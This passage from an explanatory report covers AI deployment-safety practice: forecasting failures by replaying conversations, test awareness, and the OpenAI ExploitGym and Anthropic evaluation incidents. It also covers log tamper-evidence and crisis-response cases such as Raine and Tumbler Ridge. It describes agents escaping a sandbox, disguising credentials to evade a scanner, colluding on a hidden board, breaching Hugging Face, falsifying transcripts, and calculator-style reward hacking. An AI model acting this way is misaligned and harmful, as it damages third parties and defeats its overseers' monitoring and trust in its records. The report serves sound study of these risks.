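To compare the two approaches overall, the researchers registered a scoring rule in advance. If a forecast gives a failure probability p, and graders then find K failures in N replies, the penalty is

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N.

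The penalty is larger when the forecast gave the observed count a lower probability. Deployment simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher than that of reusing GPT-5.2's rates. If neither method were really better, there would be a 66% chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation (p = 0.66), so the test does not favour the simulation. Common failures strongly affect the average. Without the category of untrue facts, the simulation would have had the lower average penalty, and without lying about tools, the gap in favour of reusing GPT-5.2's rates would have been much larger.

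Williams and colleagues report how the tests came out at three stages:

| Forecasts | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against the hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed March 6, 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised April 20, after release but before the team saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April revision followed improvements to the simulator. The later corrections fixed an error that had weakened the estimates from hard prompts, and a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of untrue facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Both errors had made the simulation look better than it was. Because the corrections came after the results, the researchers don't treat the final 0.047 as confirmation. The forecasts OpenAI had before release did not clearly beat either alternative.

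Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes the old rates hard to improve on as predictions. The simulation had a smaller error than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split favours the simulation in the first group, because the old rate is by definition off by at least a factor of 1.5 there. A company deciding whether to release a model also does not yet know which rates will change. The method is useful in practice as a warning that a particular rate may be about to change, which the old rates cannot provide.

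### Calculator hacking

The simulation can also reveal failures that the old model never showed. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began using its web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. The company discovered the behaviour in real use, but when the researchers later replayed GPT-5 conversations through GPT-5.1, their automated audit also found it, so the audit would have caught it before release.

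Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common failure. Their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of failure, from which they infer that none occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit detects every new kind of failure that appears at least ten times in the sample.

The study's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast implied that the problem was nearly gone, when it had tripled since GPT-5.2. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that a simulation of that model showed no calculator hacking. The company had changed its simulator by then, but given the earlier error, that result still needs to be checked against real use.

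### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change once they have a new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two with an extra set of replays:

- They ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations and compared the failure rate with the one in actual use. The model and the conversations are the same, so a difference points to the simulated setting.
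- They ran GPT-5.4 on openings from GPT-5.2's conversations and compared the result with the replay of its own. The model and the setting are the same, so a difference comes from the change in conversations.

The simulated setting caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If it had matched the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind the live service. The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so a forecast may be accurate by luck.

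Better software has not removed the problem. For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5 and still found a median error of a factor of 1.5, with several errors too large to be due to chance. The fifth step also failed for GPT-5.5, because changes to the simulator prevented OpenAI from fairly comparing its published forecasts with what happened after release. OpenAI promises to make that comparison possible in future.

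Changes in conversation have mattered less so far, though the study covers only a few months and one family of models. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted its system prompts during that time. Williams and colleagues conclude that the newest conversations probably make the best test. Even recent conversations, though, can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet.

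Old conversations cannot reliably predict very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. By the sampling formula given earlier, a million replies have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but they have not yet tested this. Developers still need the hard prompts and red-teaming to find such failures.

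### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently from how it would with a real user. According to OpenAI, this has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Real conversations carry fewer clues. Williams and colleagues measured the difference for GPT-5.2 in three ways:

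| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate run of GPT-5.2 classifies the exchange as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning trace mentions being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| The reasoning trace discusses grading or oversight ("metagaming") | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

When GPT-5.2 identified a test, it relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

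Oddly, the rates were slightly lower in simulation than in real use. One reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises, such as a file changing after the model last read it, make a model suspect a test even when it is working for a real user.

Newer models may weaken the advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives less weight to the last figure because several models produced that traffic. It also reports that, among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, severe misbehaviour was 57% less common with Astra than with Sol. But the system card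 also says that Astra's reasoning traces reveal less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models, so a trace that doesn't mention a test is weaker evidence that the model hasn't noticed one.

A model that suspects a test can behave either better or worse than it does in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A developer therefore cannot correct for test awareness by always adjusting the results in one direction.

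### Simulating an agent's tools

A developer can replay a chat with little more than its text. Replaying a coding agent's session is harder because the agent may have made hundreds of tool calls that read and changed files, queried databases or contacted other services. Those files and services have since changed, and nobody can fully restore them. Connecting the unreleased model to live systems instead would risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict.

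Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI employees, and gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original trajectory, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where commands could run
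- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To test how realistic the results were, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated ending of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had refined the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against this kind of judge. Later results were somewhat lower, at about 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra, with Sol as the judge.

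The original trajectory helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. This is a serious weakness, because safety teams most want to find behaviour that the old model never showed. Still, one simulation correctly predicted more severe misbehaviour with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. The predicted increases were similar in size to those OpenAI saw when it monitored its employees' real use of the model.

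### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its logs, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose contributors had agreed to publication in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent conversations. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would show a given failure less often, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

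*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying conversations from 2023 and 2024 reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about its real rate, even though the conversations took place well before that model existed. About 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one but not to detect a doubling in a failure's rate.

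The forecasts were worse for six categories linked to tool use, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat contains little tool use. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outside researchers usually can't read a model's full reasoning trace. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the traces from the grader, the average error for misaligned conduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where grading requires information about the model's uncertainty before it answered.

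Unlike private logs, public conversations are available for anyone to run through models from competing companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. Everyday failures may indicate how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failures too. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

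Outsiders can therefore make rough forecasts and comparisons, but they can't check them, because the real failure rates come from private logs. OpenAI had to compare the results with private conversations to show that WildChat works tolerably well for its own models. Williams and colleagues note that WildChat, which consists of ChatGPT conversations, may work less well for other companies' models, and they encourage those companies to test it.

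### Whose conversations are missing

The forecasts cover only people who use ChatGPT under a personal account, allow OpenAI to use their data, and attach no files. They exclude someone who opts out because she discusses her illness with ChatGPT, a bank that uses the API with its own system prompt, and a company whose staff work in ChatGPT Enterprise.

The check after release cannot reveal this gap, because it uses the same filtered traffic. Suppose that 60% of replies go to people in the sample and show a failure 10 times in 100,000, while the other 40% show it 50 times in 100,000. The forecast and the check would both give a rate of 10 in 100,000, but the true rate would be 26. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the excluded traffic differs this much, but businesses and people with sensitive problems plausibly ask for different things. OpenAI makes a similar point about its Astra simulation,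 which it considers more informative about risks inside the company than about the safety of outside users.

Under zero data retention, the provider normally has no stored conversations to replay. A customer that keeps its own logs could replay them on a new model before switching to it, but usually only after the provider has made the model available.

Limits on how long conversations can be stored also restrict which ones a developer can use. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 used conversations that ended by January 31, 2026, and the team filed the first version of the forecast on March 6. Under a strict thirty-day limit, all of those conversations would have been deleted by then. A developer with such a limit would have to use conversation openings from the last few weeks, which are probably the better choice anyway.

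## What have logs shown about AI agents that acted without permission?

Sessions with earlier models are a poor guide to an agent that does things none of them attempted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company built to work by itself for very long periods, and which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI let staff use the model on a limited, monitored basis, the model behaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not shown. OpenAI paused access until it had changed both the model and the monitoring.

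### Steps that look acceptable one at a time

In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's rules, under which entrants submit through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off outside networks, blocked the submission. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

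In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected a login credential in the first attempt and blocked it. The model then disguised the credential, and wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning trace that it did this to get around the scanner.

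Coding agents routinely query servers and edit text, so a reviewer who sees these steps one at a time will probably approve them. The reviewer can only spot the problem by reading the blocked attempt together with what the model did next.

OpenAI had designed its tests for models that work for shorter periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they were blocked, so OpenAI had little reason to test what a model would do after an hour of trying. The company also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, which a short test can't reveal.

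Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. If the model seems to be getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The company reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no counts. Its standard for low severity looks generous, since one of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out.

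### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026, and on the same day found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a particular software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran them without the classifiers it applies to its public products because it wanted to measure their full abilities. Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring of reasoning traces mainly on employees' use of coding agents and less on research runs like these.

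In its technical report on the incident, published on August 26, OpenAI gives a chronology in which the first signs appear two months before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left each other notes in a shared software repository during training, and later reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
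| June 27 | Probed the internal network during an ExploitGym run | Responders traced an alert to the run and found the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the repository, over which they had gained administrator control | Took the repository offline and rebuilt it |
| July 7–8 | Started new ExploitGym runs and set up a new message board | Had approved the restart |
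| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Did not notice |
| July 19–20 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Investigated an alert, stopped the runs and informed Hugging Face |

OpenAI's responders therefore knew about a message board two weeks before the attack, although the company says its significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

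OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning traces to training and evaluation runs. It believes the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the company expanded the system after learning what these agents had done, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar kind of incident.

### How investigators read 1,300 transcripts

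OpenAI also invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at the company's offices between July 29 and August 16. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. OpenAI gave them two main sets of records:

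- about 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its full reasoning trace

They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the unreleased research model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13 and could redact non-public information from the report.

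The choice of transcripts affected what the investigators understood. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, it ran a simple text search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. The investigators then substantially expanded and revised their report. Earlier, for example, they had thought that one important agent's name referred to a phase of a project.

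The transcripts were too long for anyone to read in six days. Many run to millions of tokens, and if they averaged two million, one person reading full time would need about 65 years. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents of their own. This used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

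Using Sol to read the transcripts was awkward because it had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second Sol agent reviewed the case and wrote that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Other analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data or invented differences between datasets. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

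### What the agents wanted

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had started with a task that couldn't be solved in the intended way. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that they were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also describes agents trying to find or steal solutions. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They did not think they could use them, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any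 flag obtained in the wrong way. In fact, OpenAI ran no such check, and the calculated flags would have passed.

The agents' reasoning traces are more direct evidence of their motives than their actions are. An agent looking for answers and one looking for clues about the scorer would search many of the same files, so a list of actions would not have shown which motive an agent had. Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When asked for each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate in many cases. Their conclusion about the main motive is probably right, but the percentages are rough.

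The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task is stronger. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

Wijk and colleagues could not determine why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, so they also don't know how those agents would have tried to finish their tasks. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although METR wants independent investigators to examine such causes too, as The Decoder reports. OpenAI investigated the training causes by reviewing reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. It found that in one training run that contributed to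 the main model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The outside investigators did not check this finding.

### Anthropic's search of its old test runs

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The tests were fictional hacking exercises, and the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. They had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

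The earliest of these incidents dated from April, roughly three months before Anthropic began its review on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by July 24. On July 27 it notified Irregular and contacted the organizations. The two it reached had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after thirty days, it would have had none from April to search.

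A small random check would probably have missed the incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. By the sampling formula given earlier, someone reading 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The transcripts show three models responding differently to signs that their targets were real:

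- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one organization in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognized in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so that it was available. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.
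- An internal research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the company had no connection with the exercise, and stopped.

The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic sees a pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better. But it cautions against firm conclusions because there were only three incidents and they were not a controlled comparison. It also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mostly believed they were attacking a simulation. The evidence for that belief comes largely from the models' written reasoning.

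### Can investigators trust the reasoning?

A reasoning trace can leave out something that influenced the model's action, or justify an action the model was going to take anyway. In two of the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise and continued the attack. The transcript can't show whether this was an honest mistake or an excuse, though Anthropic describes it as a rationalization. The research model's reasoning is easier to believe because the model wrote that its target was real and then acted accordingly.

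The agents in the Hugging Face incident were unusually open in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents assumed this, but suggest that it may be related to OpenAI's practice of trying not to train models on their reasoning traces. Agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might write less of it, or write something misleading.

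OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra's traces were less revealing, which suggests that this evidence is already getting worse. One of the Hugging Face investigators wrote, in a thread archived by the newsletter The Code, that the team had gained a fairly good overall understanding of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, but that such work looks likely to get harder.

### Missing and altered records

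The actions shown in a log can also mislead. The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. Without those times, investigators can't tell whether an agent found a weakness itself or read about it on the board first. OpenAI considered it infeasible to recover the time of every action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because the containers, the isolated environments where the agents ran commands, sometimes reset and wiped the most recent part of the record.

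Some of the agents falsified their records. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, in order to deceive a scorer they imagined. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain such false entries. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" appears to return "SPOOFTEST". The investigators looked for subtler falsification but found only small, obvious tests. However, good falsification would be hard to detect from the transcript.

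OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but it doesn't explain how this fits with the false entries in the transcripts it gave to the investigators. The agents may have falsified the results before the logging system received them. The stored log would then accurately record what the system received but still be wrong about what the agents did.

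Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because by then they had obtained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw them succeed. They think it unlikely that any changes materially affected their copy, but could not rule it out.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

Companies can make it harder to change a log after the fact. Append-only storage accepts new records but refuses to alter or delete old ones, often for a set period. Hash chaining makes changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on both the new record and the previous fingerprint:

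new fingerprint = H(previous fingerprint, new record)

Here is a chain of three records, with invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones:

| Record | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 Opened the settings file | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 14:03 Sent data to an outside server | 7c1e | b05a |
| 14:04 Deleted temporary files | b05a | 39d4 |

If an agent later changes the second record to "Ran the tests", an auditor who recalculates its fingerprint will get something other than b05a and know the record was altered. But hash functions are public, so an agent that can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every later fingerprint and make the chain look intact. To detect this, the company has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, 39d4, somewhere the agent can't reach. The auditor can also use the copy to check whether anyone has removed records from the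 end of the log. Append-only storage needs a similar separation, because an agent with enough control over the storage system may be able to turn the restriction off.

Neither technique proves that every event was logged. If an agent sends data to an outside server and nothing records it, the chain will have no gap. The chain will also preserve a false result that reaches the logging system, just as it would a true one.

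Investigators need a second record from a different source to find events missing from a log. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that posted them. They estimate that the transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board, though a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. OpenAI also used a second source to link its agents to the attack. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its breach.

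## What should a company do when a conversation suggests that someone is in danger?

When a ChatGPT user writes about killing himself or someone else, OpenAI may have only hours to respond, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked after the damage was done. OpenAI also can't be sure whether the user means it. Its options range from showing a helpline number to calling the police. All of them depend on a program or a person reviewing the conversation, and none involves training a model on it.

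### From flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how the company handles possible violence:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, analyse what users write and how they behave, and flag conversations or accounts.
2. Trained staff read the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation of the rules, or pass the case on.
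3. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI disables the account and may ban the person's other accounts. The user can appeal.
4. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
5. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

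OpenAI can ban a user just for breaking its rules, but it has to judge what the user will do next before making a referral. It can therefore ban someone without telling anyone else.

OpenAI handles danger to the user differently. ChatGPT gives crisis line numbers and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust. According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*, the company said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private. It makes an exception for teenagers. Under OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), if software and human reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, the company may alert parents and share information that they or emergency responders need to protect the child.

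Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarizes further steps that OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, the company has also notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. Because no one reviews the decision before a chat ends automatically, every false alarm will cut off a user's chat.

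### How many users show signs of a crisis

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated how often such conversations occur:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

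In the first row, the share of users counts only explicit indicators, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some people appear in more than one row. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two shares of users come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. By February 2026, it had passed 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, that would mean about 1.35 million and 630,000 people.

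OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed definitions of each kind of sign, having outside clinicians review them, and measuring how often the signs appeared in real traffic. It calls the results an initial analysis and warns that small differences in method can change them significantly. It also acknowledges that a detector has to raise some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, but it publishes neither the false alarm rate nor the share of real cases found. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce the 0.01% figure for psychosis and mania even if no user had either. The same detector would also miss people who hide their symptoms. The estimates are probably good enough to show that very many people are in distress, but not to show whether the number is rising.

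The model has to handle most of these conversations itself, because having people review them would take a large staff. OpenAI would need 5,000 full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of 1.2 million users a week. The company reports that in its tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so failures should be less common in ordinary use.

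### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI allegedly never stopped a conversation, although it blocked requests for copyrighted text.

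OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. Both sides' accounts are claims rather than court findings, and they are partly compatible, since a chatbot could recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous answers.

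If the family's numbers are right, a company that set its threshold for human review at 90% would have sent reviewers only 23 of the 377 flags. The rise over four months was a clearer warning than most of the individual messages, but a grader that scores one message at a time can't detect it. The lawyers allege that the last photograph he sent scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite his earlier messages.

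The lawyers also cite OpenAI documentation that puts the accuracy of its moderation tool at up to 99.8% for self-harm, but accuracy means little when such messages are so rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.95% of the time. The lawyers also don't explain, in the passage with the 377 flags, how they obtained the scores. OpenAI may have logged them at the time, or the lawyers may have run the messages through its moderation tool afterwards. Only scores logged at the time would show that the company had the warnings while he was alive.

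The family wants ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The complaint alleges that OpenAI's instructions from May 2024 told the model never to quit such a conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. Ending the chat would prevent that, but it would also cut off a person in crisis from a chatbot that might still persuade them to call a helpline. The automatic endings that OpenAI announced in October 2026 apply when a user fixates on violence or on harming another person.

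### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

An automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 for descriptions of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that reviewers had not identified the credible and imminent planning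 that a referral required at the time.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT, because she used a second account that OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shootings. The provincial government later complained that OpenAI had not mentioned that it might hold evidence when it met an official on February 11 to discuss a possible Canadian office, a meeting arranged weeks earlier. OpenAI asked for a police contact the day after the meeting, according to Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026).

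Castanet's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* reports that Solomon summoned the company's safety staff to Ottawa and kept all options for regulation open. In a letter written two days after the meeting, O'Leary promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of OpenAI's flagging thresholds. She added that the company had already loosened its criteria for referring an account some months before, so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologized for not alerting the police. David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient," according to DW.

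The dispute now also covers what ChatGPT told her. In September 2026, Mother Jones published what it described as her conversations, without disclosing its sources. CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) reports that the magazine alleged ChatGPT gave her tactical advice and explained how to get around its safeguards. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. By then, the province, survivors and witnesses were suing OpenAI, and the RCMP was still investigating. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight US states sued the company in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

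OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today doesn't show that the new criteria are better, because the company already knew what the user had gone on to do. Judging the criteria would also require knowing how many other people wrote similar things in June 2025 and never hurt anyone, and O'Leary doesn't give that number. Police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns, so it is unclear what a referral would have achieved.

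### How many innocent people for each real threat?

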